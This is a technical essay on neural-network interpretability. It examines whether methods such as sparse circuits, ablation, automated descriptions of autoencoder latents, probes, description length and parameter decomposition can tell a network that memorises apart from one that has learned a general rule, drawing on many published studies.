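In early experiments, Gao and colleagues tried copying activations between paired inputs, the approach that Lasy and colleagues used. It gave good scores more easily, but the circuits were unsatisfying. The method misses any part of the computation that is the same in both inputs of a pair. If both contain the same variable name, for example, the resulting circuit leaves out the part that copies the name. This may be one reason the 14-edge circuit is so small.

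Sparse weights can also store facts about the training data. Gao and colleagues gave their models a separate lookup table of how often each token follows each other token, so that the sparse weights wouldn't have to memorise these frequencies. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, and none of the entries has to be zero. Although the table stores these frequencies directly, it was reasonable to leave it out of the sparsity limit because its contents are easy to understand.

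### When the rule is sparser

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found that generalisation was sparser than memorisation, the reverse of what the findings so far suggest. They trained networks with one layer of 1,000 units on 1,000 examples. Each example was a list of 40 values, each +1 or −1. The right answer was the product of three of these values, and the network had to learn which three. Like Nanda's transformer, these networks fitted the training set first and generalised much later.

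At each stage of training, Merrill and colleagues ranked the units by the size of their incoming weights and found the smallest number of top-ranked units that gave the same prediction as the full network on every input in a set. This number was large while the network was only fitting its training examples. It fell by orders of magnitude when held-out accuracy jumped, and at the end of five training runs it was 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8. They attribute the fall to weight decay, which dominates training once the network has almost no training errors left to correct. Researchers could in principle detect the jump in accuracy from this number, which they can calculate using only training data.

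Eight units are enough because three values of ±1 can form only eight patterns. In one construction by Merrill and colleagues, each unit detects one pattern. For instance, a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) outputs 1 if all three values are +1 and 0 otherwise. They also give a six-unit construction, and suspect that their networks learned one of the two. A four-unit solution also exists, but training did not produce it.

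The apparent contradiction comes from counting units in two different ways. Merrill and colleagues counted the units needed for all the inputs, whereas Maini and colleagues counted those behind one answer at a time. On any single input, the eight-unit solution has exactly one active unit, just like a lookup network, but a lookup network for the same task would need a unit for each of the 1,000 training examples.

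| Network | Active units on one training input | Units needed for the whole training set |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup network, addition | 1 | 3,831 |
| Rotation network, addition | about 256 (estimate) | up to 512 |
| Lookup network, product of three values | 1 | 1,000 |
| Eight-unit rule of Merrill and colleagues | 1 | 8 |

Per-example sparsity therefore favours the memoriser in the addition task and gives a tie in the other task, while the count over the whole training set favours the rule in both. Lasy's circuits fall somewhere between these two measures, since each had to work for many passages but only for one kind of decision.

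An analyst can use this difference by repeating a circuit search with 10, 100 and 1,000 inputs. The circuit grows by one unit for every added pair in the lookup network, but stops growing at eight units with the eight-unit rule. Growth is a strong sign of separate storage, but a circuit that stops growing does not prove that the network has learned a rule. A trained memoriser can store many answers in the same units, and its circuit also stops growing once it includes every unit.

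The count over the whole dataset also depends on which components one counts. Nanda's transformer had 512 units both when it had only memorised and after it had learned to add, so a count of units might show little difference between the two stages. The rule looks compact if one counts frequencies instead, but Nanda and colleagues had to understand a good deal about the network before they knew to do that.

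The early networks may also have done more than memorise. Merrill and colleagues describe the dense stage as "not exactly memorizing", based on a separate experiment with addition. In that experiment, accuracy on new pairs before the late jump matched the share of pairs that the network could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling a training pair. With division, where the order matters, accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero. So the dense networks may combine stored answers with simple regularities, which makes them a less certain example of memorisation than a network trained on random labels.

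### Earlier studies of ablation and pruning

The idea that memorisation takes up more of a network predates these experiments. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that a network that has memorised its labels needs a longer description than one that has found structure in the data. The memorising network should therefore use more of its capacity, so removing a random unit is more likely to damage something the network uses.

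They tested this on three image datasets by removing units in random order and measuring training accuracy after each removal. Networks trained on random labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels, although the size of the drop did not always follow the share of random labels exactly. Among 192 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with true labels and various settings, those more robust to ablation also tended to have higher test accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.914.

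This agrees with Maini's result that memorised answers were easier to break. But it depends on redundancy, which a rule need not have. Suppose a network contains the eight units of Merrill's rule and 992 idle ones, and an analyst removes a tenth of all the units at random. Each of the eight has a one in ten chance of being removed, so the network loses a tenth of its answers on average. A lookup network with 1,000 units for 1,000 examples also loses a tenth. The two networks therefore have the same average ablation curve, even though only the first contains a rule.

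A memoriser can also be redundant. If the lookup network for addition had ten copies of every unit, removing half of all units at random would still leave at least one copy for 99.9% of the pairs. Morcos and colleagues expected that networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each training step, could protect their stored answers in a similar way, by copying them. In their experiments, networks trained on random labels withstood ablation up to about the share of units that dropout had switched off in training, then deteriorated quickly. An ablation test on a network trained with dropout should therefore remove well over that share of units.

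They also found that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance. Removing units that respond mainly to one class of image did no more damage than removing unselective ones, and in the CIFAR-10 networks it tended to do less.

The correlation of 0.914 comes from one dataset and one type of network, so it may not carry over to others. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) compares eight single measures of a network's complexity or of its sensitivity to changes in the weights. None consistently ranks networks correctly by the gap between training and test performance. In one setting, even the best measure ranked 16.2% of network pairs in the wrong order.

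Another problem with pruning studies is that overall accuracy does not show which answers a network has lost. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) removed up to 90% of the weights of ImageNet networks during training, and trained 30 networks at each pruning level. At 90%, average test accuracy fell only from 76.68% to 72.60%, but the pruned networks' most common prediction differed from the unpruned networks' on 5,136 test images, about a tenth of the total.

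These images were harder than average. The unpruned networks classified only 39.81% of a sample of them correctly. Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to describe a mixture of affected and unaffected images. The participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20.05% of the affected images, compared with 8.90% of the others. Labelling required a fine distinction between similar classes for 43.55% of the affected images and 8.9% of the others.

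The experiment does not establish that pruning removes memorised examples and leaves the general mechanism intact. The affected images came from the test set, so the networks had never stored answers for them. The pruned networks may have lost stored training examples that resembled these images, or general features that only difficult images require. Repeating the comparison on training images, with some labels deliberately randomised, would help to separate the two explanations.

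## Tests of whether the parts are readable

Finding the few components behind a behaviour doesn't help much if nobody can tell what they do, so researchers also test whether each component has a simple description. The lookup network for addition does as well on this test as any network could, because each unit has a complete description of the form "active on 17 + 45, writes 62". The rotation network does much worse, because an exact description of a typical unit needs a wave with a frequency, phase and offset.

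### Descriptions written by a language model

Large networks have too many components for people to describe by hand, so researchers often use language models instead. In automated interpretability, one model reads examples on which a component is active and writes a short description. A second model uses only that description to predict the component's activity on other examples, and the score measures how accurate the predictions are.

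The components are often the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Each latent is one entry in that dictionary and ideally corresponds to one property of the text.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives one version of the procedure, known as simulation scoring. The researcher records the latent's activation on 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text and rescales it to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 writes a description from five of the 20 most active fragments. GPT-3.5 then predicts the activation on every token of ten other fragments, five highly active and five random. The score is the correlation

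r = Σ(a_i − ā)(p_i − p̄) / √(Σ(a_i − ā)² · Σ(p_i − p̄)²)

where a_i is the true activation on token i, p_i is the prediction, and ā and p̄ are their averages.

Detection scoring is cheaper because the second model only has to decide whether a passage activates the latent at all. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, had GPT-4o-mini describe each latent from up to 15 passages, then tested the description on 50 passages that activated the latent and 50 that did not. The score is the share of correct decisions, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes as

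(1/M) Σ 1[ŷ_m = y_m]

where M is the number of passages, y_m records whether passage m activates the latent, ŷ_m is the model's decision, and 1[ ] equals 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. A third variant, fuzzing, marks some tokens in a passage and asks whether they fit the description.

The lookup unit gets a perfect score on all of these tests. Its description predicts an activation of 1 for 17 + 45 and 0 for everything else, so the correlation over all 12,769 pairs is exactly 1. This unit is active on only one pair, so the description can't be tested on a second active input. In the variant with the constant −0.5, however, the unit for 17 + 45 is active on 225 pairs. The description "weak if the first number is 17 or the second is 45, three times as strong if both" is exact on all of them, including pairs that the network never saw in training, even though the network's answers don't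 generalise perfectly.

The rotation network's units would probably score badly, since a language model is unlikely to recognise a wave in 15 pairs of arbitrary symbols. Results from ordinary language models also suggest that the score favours sparse activity. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a detection score, where chance is 0.5, of 0.866 for a transformer that keeps only a few units active at a time and 0.605 for a dense one with the same validation loss. A dense model of the same width as the sparse one scored 0.667. The sparse units may well be easier to understand, but a lookup network is even sparser, so it could also score well despite only memorising its data.

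The choice of test passages also affects the score. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham and colleagues got significantly lower scores when they used only random fragments, though their latents still beat the alternatives. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compared the effect of the SAE's size with the effects of the text collection, the sampled examples, the describing model and the wording, and found that these evaluation choices account for most of the variation in scores.

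A scorer can do well without reading the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 latents of the language model GPT-2 small. The software had cropped the active passages so that the strongest activation usually fell on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive passages) of 0.979, while the language models that had read the descriptions scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, but a rule that only counts them, and so depends less on the reconstruction, scored 0.969.

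The remedy is to repeat the test with descriptions shuffled between latents. On passages cropped at random positions, one scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the true descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, so it was using the descriptions on those passages. The lookup network would still pass this check because its descriptions are all different and all correct.

### Random labels and random weights

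A more direct check is to run the method on a network that cannot contain what the method is supposed to find. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) for maps that highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a network's prediction. They trained networks on pictures of digits and clothing, once with the true labels and once with the labels shuffled. The second network was a memorising control, which reached over 95% accuracy on its training images but only chance accuracy on test images. They then made saliency maps of the same images from both networks and measured how similarly the maps ranked the pixels.

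In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This took 17 stages for an Inception network trained on ImageNet. Plain gradients (how much the output changes when a pixel changes) and GradCAM passed because their maps changed in both tests. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed as the weights became random. On the random-label network, Guided BackProp also still highlighted most of the digit. The researchers compare such methods to an edge detector, which produces a convincing outline of a bird without using a network.

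Other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, but the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately when it included the sign of each pixel's effect. A later study, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), reports that the outcome also depends on how the weights are randomised.

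Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the network, not which of two maps came from the memoriser. In the lookup network, the gradient of the right answer's total highlights only the two numbers in the input, so the map is as tidy as possible. In the rotation network, nearly all of the 226 input values would have some effect, because every number has its own angle.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the random-weight test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with three random versions: the model before training, one with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, and one that kept only the trained embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. As a further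 control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a repeated token had a different vector each time.

They trained SAEs on 100 million tokens at various layers of each model, sampled 100 latents from each SAE, and had a version of Llama 3.1 70B write and score the descriptions. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower. This agrees with earlier work where the scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

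One latent in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model shows how this can happen. Its strongest examples all contain the word "papers", and its description is about that word. Each token has its own fixed vector, and random layers preserve enough of the differences between these vectors for an SAE to recover them. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. So the trained models contain more complex latents, but the average score does not reflect this.

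Korznikov and colleagues instead used a trained language model and made parts of the SAE random. In their mildest version, each dictionary direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 means identical directions, 0 means directions at right angles). This SAE performed about as well as a fully trained one in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), finding concepts with single latents (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

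The baseline is less random than these numbers suggest. A cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn by 37°, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to it. The weights that decide when a latent is active were also still trained. When Korznikov and colleagues froze those weights at random values, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Their experiment with artificial data is more worrying. They mixed 3,200 known features into vectors of 100 numbers, with some features much more common than others. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variance in the data. The fourth recovered 43% of the features.

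Harder tests separate trained dictionaries from random ones. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compares latents with expert annotations of clinical trials. Latents from a trained dictionary detected 58 attributes with an F1 score (which penalises both false alarms and misses) above 0.5, while those from a random dictionary of the same size detected 19. On the harder of two description tests, 25% of the trained latents passed, compared with 4% of the random ones. For images, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that scores based on matching latents to labelled concepts are much lower for untrained SAEs than for trained ones, while another common measure is higher.

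Random weights are a different control from random labels. A network with random weights has memorised nothing, so these experiments show that readable parts can exist without any learning, but not how the scores treat memorised answers. Testing that would require training a transformer on random labels, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their image networks, and scoring its components. Neither Heap's nor Korznikov's comparison includes such a network. The hand-built example suggests that some networks that memorise would score very well.

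### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the property. But the probe might have memorised the answers itself. It could learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb" without the network representing anything about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang dealt with this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They then define

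selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For part-of-speech tagging, linear probes had higher selectivity than multi-layer probes of similar accuracy. Selectivity also distinguished the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, from a random representation that gave about the same tagging accuracy. The ELMo layer had much higher selectivity.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that on an artificial bracket-matching task, real probes reached an accuracy of 1.000 while control probes stayed at about 0.24, the accuracy of guessing from position alone. That is a selectivity of about 0.76.

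Pimentel and colleagues criticise this method in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task. This makes the control task unusually easy, and the best model for it is "a pure memorizer" that guesses the most common label for unknown words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the researchers switched to a random language model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the network's activations as well as on the probe's ability to memorise.

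For the lookup network, selectivity depends on where the analyst places the probe. Suppose the analyst trains a probe on some of the 3,831 stored pairs to classify the remainder as even or odd, then tests it on the others. If the probe reads the hidden units, it performs at chance, because each test pair activates a unit that was silent throughout the probe's training. It does no better than a control probe trained on random labels, so selectivity is about zero. If the probe reads the 113 output values instead, it classifies every test pair correctly. The control probe, with a random label for each pair, still gets about half right, so selectivity is about 0.5, even though every answer came from a table. High selectivity shows that the activations carry the property, but not how the network computed it.

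The design of the control also matters. If the analyst gives each *remainder* a random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for each word, the control probe on the output layer scores 100% and selectivity falls to zero. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for a similar reason. Its probes could succeed just by detecting where in a model's reasoning a state came from, so one control gives each position a fixed random label and the other shuffles the real labels within each position. With the shuffled labels, selectivity stayed positive for all 50 probes, so position alone does not explain their success.

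Voita and Titov replaced accuracy with a number of bits in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations x_i, but only Alice has the labels y_i. Using a probe's predicted probabilities p, she can send Bob the labels in

L = −Σ log₂ p(y_i | x_i)

bits. Bob also needs the probe. One solution is a prequential code, in which a probe trained only on the earlier labels prices each new one, so that Alice never has to send the probe separately. The total then reflects the effort of learning the property as well as the final accuracy. Voita and Titov found this measure more informative and more stable than standard probe accuracy.

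In the lookup network, a probe for even remainders trained on all 3,831 stored pairs gets 100% accuracy on those pairs from either the hidden units or the outputs, but the codelengths differ. From the hidden units, the probe can't predict the label of a new pair, so each label takes one bit to encode, for a total of about 3,831 bits. From the outputs, an ideal probe only has to learn the label of each of the 113 remainders once, which takes roughly 113 bits. Codelength therefore shows that the property is hard to read from the hidden units, but like selectivity, it still gives the memoriser a good score at the output layer.

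### Does memorisation have intermediate steps?

Probing the output layer is uninformative because both kinds of network have the answer there, so it is more useful to look between the input and the answer. In the post series *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) investigated how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They narrowed the task down to five MLP layers with about 50,000 units, which reliably gave the sports of 1,500 athletes, but could not explain how the layers did it.

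The Google DeepMind team argues in the fourth post that this failure was to be expected. They distinguish microfeatures, which pick out one example or a few closely related ones ("is Michael Jordan"), from macrofeatures, which many examples share ("first name is George"). In a pure memorisation task, knowing the answers for some examples doesn't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. If a network could compute a macrofeature from the input that was relevant to the answer, that feature would improve its guesses about new examples, and the task would not be pure memorisation. The intermediate values of a network that purely memorises must therefore be either irrelevant macrofeatures or arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures, and the only complete explanation of the network is the table of its answers.

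They also point out that one can read any unit as a table, even in a network that generalises. For example, one can describe a unit that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge as 3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge), and so on for every input in a finite set. Finding such a description is therefore not evidence of memorisation. The test is whether the unit also has a shorter description in terms of properties that many inputs share, as an edge detector does in an image network.

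This suggests a test in which an analyst looks for an intermediate value with a short description that covers many inputs, checks that the description holds on new inputs, and ablates the value to see whether the answers depend on it. The rotation network passes because its angles meet these conditions. The lookup network's only intermediate values are its units' activations, each of which is a microfeature such as "17 and 45 are both present". The argument therefore holds for the lookup network if "meaningful" refers to a property shared by many inputs. If it only means "easy to describe", the lookup network passes too.

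However, the original argument is about tasks, and addition is not a pure memorisation task. Useful macrofeatures exist for addition, so a network that memorises sums could contain some of them by accident, or use them to distinguish its stored answers, much as the attention heads did in Nguyen and colleagues' random-string transformers. A general intermediate step is evidence that part of the computation is general, but the last step may still be a lookup table.

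Finding no intermediate step is weaker evidence. An analyst may not recognise one that exists. Someone who examined the rotation network without thinking of sines and cosines, for example, would probably miss its intermediate step. A general mechanism may also have no intermediate step. A network can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit with one weight of 1.8 and a constant of 32, computing nothing between input and output. It would fail the test even though it is right for every temperature.

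Many real tasks fall between the two extremes. The Google DeepMind team gives the example of English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but the plural of "child" has to be memorised. Even the team's athlete task was not pure memorisation, since the last token of a name gives some information about the sport. In such tasks, the test may find a real intermediate step that explains most of the answers but not the stored exceptions.

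## When the explanation memorises and the network does not

Researchers usually fit an explanation to a sample of a network's activations or outputs. The fitting procedure may store that sample even if the network itself has learned a rule.

### A dictionary with one entry per activation

The simplest example is a sparse autoencoder, which researchers judge mainly by its reconstruction error and the number of active dictionary entries. Suppose the sample has 10,000 activation vectors of 768 numbers each. A dictionary with 10,000 entries, each a copy of one vector, reconstructs the sample without error using only one active entry per vector. This dictionary gets the best possible score on both measures without identifying any structure in the activations.

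At 8 bits per number, the copies take 10,000 × 768 × 8 = 61.4 million bits, the same as the raw activations. Recording which entry belongs to which vector takes another 13.3 bits per vector, so the explanation is slightly longer than the data it explains.

Storing a dictionary of 1,000 entries takes 6.1 million bits. Each vector has 20 active entries, and recording each one takes 18 bits, 10 to identify it and 8 for its strength. This adds 3.6 million bits over the whole sample. The total is about 9.7 million bits, less than a sixth of the number needed for the copies.

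This comparison assumes that both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. The smaller one will normally leave some error, and correcting it takes extra bits. But the saving of almost 52 million bits is 6.7 bits for each of the 7.68 million numbers, so the smaller dictionary still needs fewer bits overall unless the corrections need nearly as many as sending the activations from scratch.

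The copies do give a shorter description if one counts only the active entries and leaves out the dictionary, because they take 13.3 bits per vector and the smaller dictionary takes 360. They also give a shorter description for samples of fewer than about 1,060 vectors, because storing a dictionary of 1,000 shared entries then takes more bits than it saves.

### Whether the dictionary counts

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing between sparse autoencoders by description length instead of sparsity. They imagine sending activations to a friend in two parts: the active entries for each vector, and a decoder that turns them back into activations. The decoder contains the dictionary. Since its size does not depend on the number of vectors, they argue that the active entries dominate the cost on a large dataset, and their figures leave the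 decoder out. The cost per vector is then at most about

L₀(B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the number of active entries, B is the number of bits for the strength of each one, and D is the number of entries in the dictionary.

For a published autoencoder on GPT-2, with 65 active entries out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits, although the comparison is a little unfair because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance. For the memorising extreme, Ayonrinde and colleagues use a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, and report 13,993 bits. This is 7 × 1,999, but their formula adds the 7 bits instead of multiplying by them, which gives about 2,006. With this correction, the memorising dictionary still takes more bits than the autoencoder, but fewer than sending the activations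 directly.

A real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, which makes memorising look far better. For a dictionary with one entry for each of a billion actual activations, the formula gives 37 bits per token: 30 to pick an entry and 7 for its strength. The ordinary autoencoder needs about 38 times as many.

The comparison is only correct if it counts the bits in the dictionary. Every new activation adds an entry of 5,376 bits to the memorising dictionary, which brings its total to about 5,413 bits per token, more than sending the activations directly. The ordinary dictionary takes 134 million bits, or 0.13 bits per token when spread over a billion tokens. Leaving out the dictionary is therefore harmless if its size is fixed, but if it grows with the data, leaving it out omits nearly all the bits.

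Ayonrinde and colleagues still got a sensible result on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active entries, and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error on test images. The widest and sparsest dictionaries had entries that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while the narrowest had entries for dots and small fragments. The dictionary that gave the shortest description was in between, with entries for pen strokes that many digits share. Using test images probably contributed to this result, since a dictionary of copied training digits would reconstruct new digits poorly.

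They also analysed feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one broad entry with several narrower ones. One earlier study found dozens of entries for the letter "P" in different contexts. In the extreme case, each entry is a copy of a single data point.

Their toy example has two properties, A and B, each either present or absent. The dictionary can have one entry for each property, or it can be split into three entries for "only A", "only B" and "both". Splitting always reduces the average number of active entries, because "both" then needs one entry instead of two, but it doesn't always shorten the description. If each property occurs independently 10% of the time, splitting lowers the average number of active entries from 0.20 to 0.19 but lengthens the description from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If each still occurs 10% of the time but they occur together 9% of the time, splitting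 shortens the description to about 0.60 bits. Minimising description length therefore favours a separate entry for "both" only when the combination is common.

### Dividing up the weights

A dictionary can grow freely because its entries are not part of the network. Parameter decomposition instead divides the network's own weights into components. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which has three requirements: the components must sum to the network's weights (faithfulness), as few as possible should be needed on any input (minimality), and each should involve as little computation as possible (simplicity).

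APD was expensive, since every component was as large as the whole network, and it needed careful tuning. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it cheaper with a method called SPD. It divides each weight matrix W into components of the form U_c V_cᵀ. Such a component has rank one, meaning that it reads a single direction of the incoming activations and writes a single direction of the output. The faithfulness loss is the average squared difference between the weights and the sum of the components:

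L_faithfulness = (1/N) Σ (W_ij − Σ_c U_ic V_jc)²

where the outer sum runs over all N weights. For minimality, a helper network predicts how important each component is on input x, as a number g_c(x) between 0 and 1. SPD penalises these numbers:

L_minimality = Σ_c |g_c(x)|^p

With a small p, this is close to a count of the components with any importance. On its own, the penalty would push every g_c to zero, so SPD also checks whether the network can really do without the components it calls unimportant. It multiplies each component by a mask

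m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with importance 1 always stays fully on, while a component with importance 0 can end up at any strength. The reconstruction loss compares the outputs of the original and the masked network:

L_reconstruction = D(f(x | W), f(x | W′))

where W′ is the sum of the masked components and D measures the difference between two outputs. Simplicity needs no loss of its own in SPD, because every component has rank one.

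*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended this to a complete small language model, with four layers and 67 million weights, using a method called VPD. VPD divided 24 of the model's weight matrices into about 10,000 components that have some effect. On average, 205 of these are important for a given token.

VPD makes two main changes. In addition to random masks, it uses masks that an optimiser chooses to damage the output as much as possible, which is adversarial ablation. It also adds a penalty on how often a component is important:

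L_frequency = Σ_c s_c log₂(1 + s_c)

This leaves out a constant factor. Here s_c is the sum of |g_c(x)|^p over a batch of inputs. If every importance is 0 or 1, s_c is the number of inputs on which the component is important.

### A made-up component for every input

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* argued that faithfulness, the requirement that weight components sum to the original weights, prevents feature splitting. A method that reconstructs activations can keep adding narrower entries to its dictionary, but extra weight components would stop the sum from matching the original weights.

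Bushnaq and colleagues give a counterexample. For every input x, they invent a low-rank component θ_x that produces the network's output on x by itself. This component has importance 1 on x and 0 on every other input. They then add one leftover component, equal to the original weights minus the sum of all the θ_x, and give it importance 0 on every input.

The components now sum exactly to the original weights. Each training input needs only one component, and the output is perfect as long as all the others are switched off. Bushnaq and colleagues call this decomposition a "giant lookup table". Anyone could construct it from the network's outputs without looking inside the network, and it would be useless on new inputs.

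The frequency penalty makes the problem worse. Suppose one real component is important on 100 inputs. Its frequency penalty is 100 × log₂(101), or about 666. If a hundred made-up components replace it, each important on one input, their total frequency penalty is 100 × log₂(2) = 100. The minimality penalty is 100 in both cases. VPD gives the frequency penalty half the weight of the minimality penalty, so splitting reduces the combined penalty from about 433 to 150.

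The difference is larger still for the network that adds by rotation. Even if each of its five frequencies were a single component, all five would be important on all 3,831 training pairs, giving a frequency penalty of about 228,000. Using one made-up component per pair instead would reduce the penalty to 3,831.

The penalty makes sense because a rank-one component can combine two unrelated jobs that rarely occur on the same input, and minimality gives no reason to separate them. Bushnaq and colleagues derive the logarithm by arguing that the more often a component is used, the more precisely its weights must be specified to keep the total error low. But they don't count the information needed to specify an additional component. When they later group rank-one components by description length, they leave out the length of the dictionary because it is counted only once and becomes negligible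 on a large dataset. As with the sparse autoencoders, this assumption fails when the dictionary grows with the data, so something else has to rule out the lookup table.

### How partial ablation rejects the table

A small example shows why the made-up components fail. Suppose part of a network passes on a two-dimensional activation unchanged, so its weight matrix is the identity. Two components describe it fully, one for each coordinate. If an activation lies along the first axis, ablating the second component by any amount leaves the output unchanged. If it lies between the axes, both components are important and neither is ablated.

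Take 100 activation vectors of length 1, spread evenly over half a circle, and give each vector h_i its own component h_i h_iᵀ. This component maps h_i to itself, so the output for h_i is right when only that component is on. However, the 100 components add up to 50 times the identity, so the leftover component must be −49 times the identity.

With every component on, the excess cancels and the output is correct. Switching off only the leftover component makes the output 50 times too large. Keeping the leftover component and h_i's own component but switching off the other 99 gives −48h_i, which is far too large and in the opposite direction. The test allows all of these settings because, according to the decomposition, neither the leftover component nor the other 99 matter on this input, so the decomposition fails the test.

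For the same reason, robustness lets us combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second input, the network with both sets on should give roughly the right output on both. Real components that have no effect on each other's inputs pass this check. The example fails it because switching on the components of two neighbouring vectors nearly doubles the output.

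Random masks would usually catch a failure this large, but they can miss errors that appear only in particular combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the adversary could make the output worse than random when it chose masks for decompositions trained without it. They also warn against training the masked network in only one setting, with each component's strength equal to its importance. Reconstruction then becomes almost perfect, but the decomposition captures no more of the network's computation.

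In practice, VPD did not use extra components to memorise. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with half, one, two and four times the original number of components, and each time it used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them. For comparison, they trained transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. The transcoders used nearly all their dictionary entries, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

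In one type of transcoder, 57.0% of the entries in the smaller dictionary had more than one close match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD. This is weaker evidence than the steady number of components in use, because VPD components from different runs were not very similar in general, so few would have had two close matches even if splitting had occurred.

The transcoders also became closely fitted to their training conditions. Some were trained with each layer receiving the model's original activations, and the best of these raised the model's loss by only 0.18 when they replaced all four MLP blocks. When each layer instead received activations distorted by the earlier transcoders, these transcoders raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on distorted activations failed in a similar way on the original ones. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting, so it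 was worse than the best transcoders under their own training conditions but much more consistent.

### Six components or 150

The difference between ordinary and adversarial ablation is clearest in the sentence "The princess lost her crown." The language model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the components behind this prediction twice, once with all other components switched off and once with random and adversarial ablation.

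The simple search found six components in two pathways that are easy to understand. One carries the information that "princess" is female forward to the next word. The other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun such as "her" more likely. The second search found 150 components, and its two strongest pathways were almost the same as those in the smaller set. The table gives the probability of "her" under each kind of ablation.

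| Components kept | Others switched off | Others randomly ablated | Others adversarially ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six components are an excellent explanation by the usual standard, because they are few and readable and predict the right word with more confidence than the whole model. The extra confidence should be a warning, because a faithful explanation would reproduce the model's probability of 0.586. The larger set also gives too high a probability when the other components are off, because both searches rewarded a high probability for "her" without requiring it to match the model's.

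Only the adversary separates the two sets. The six components can produce "her", but they can't suppress other parts of the model that would predict something else, and a suitable partial ablation lets those parts determine the output. Using random ablation in the search produced a set of 14 components, which also fell below 0.0005 under the adversary. Even the set of 150 is only fairly robust, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not work out what all of it does.

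The six components can fail this test without being a stored answer to one sentence. They also predict "her" after "The lady lost", although random ablation then reduces its probability to 0.275. For "The prince lost his crown", the simple search found another six components, which predicted "his" when given the sentence about the princess. This suggests that the male pronoun is the model's default. These components are real parts of a mechanism that handles more than one sentence, but they don't fully account for it. Adversarial ablation therefore rejects incomplete sets of real components as well as invented ones, and an analyst needs further evidence to tell which it has rejected.

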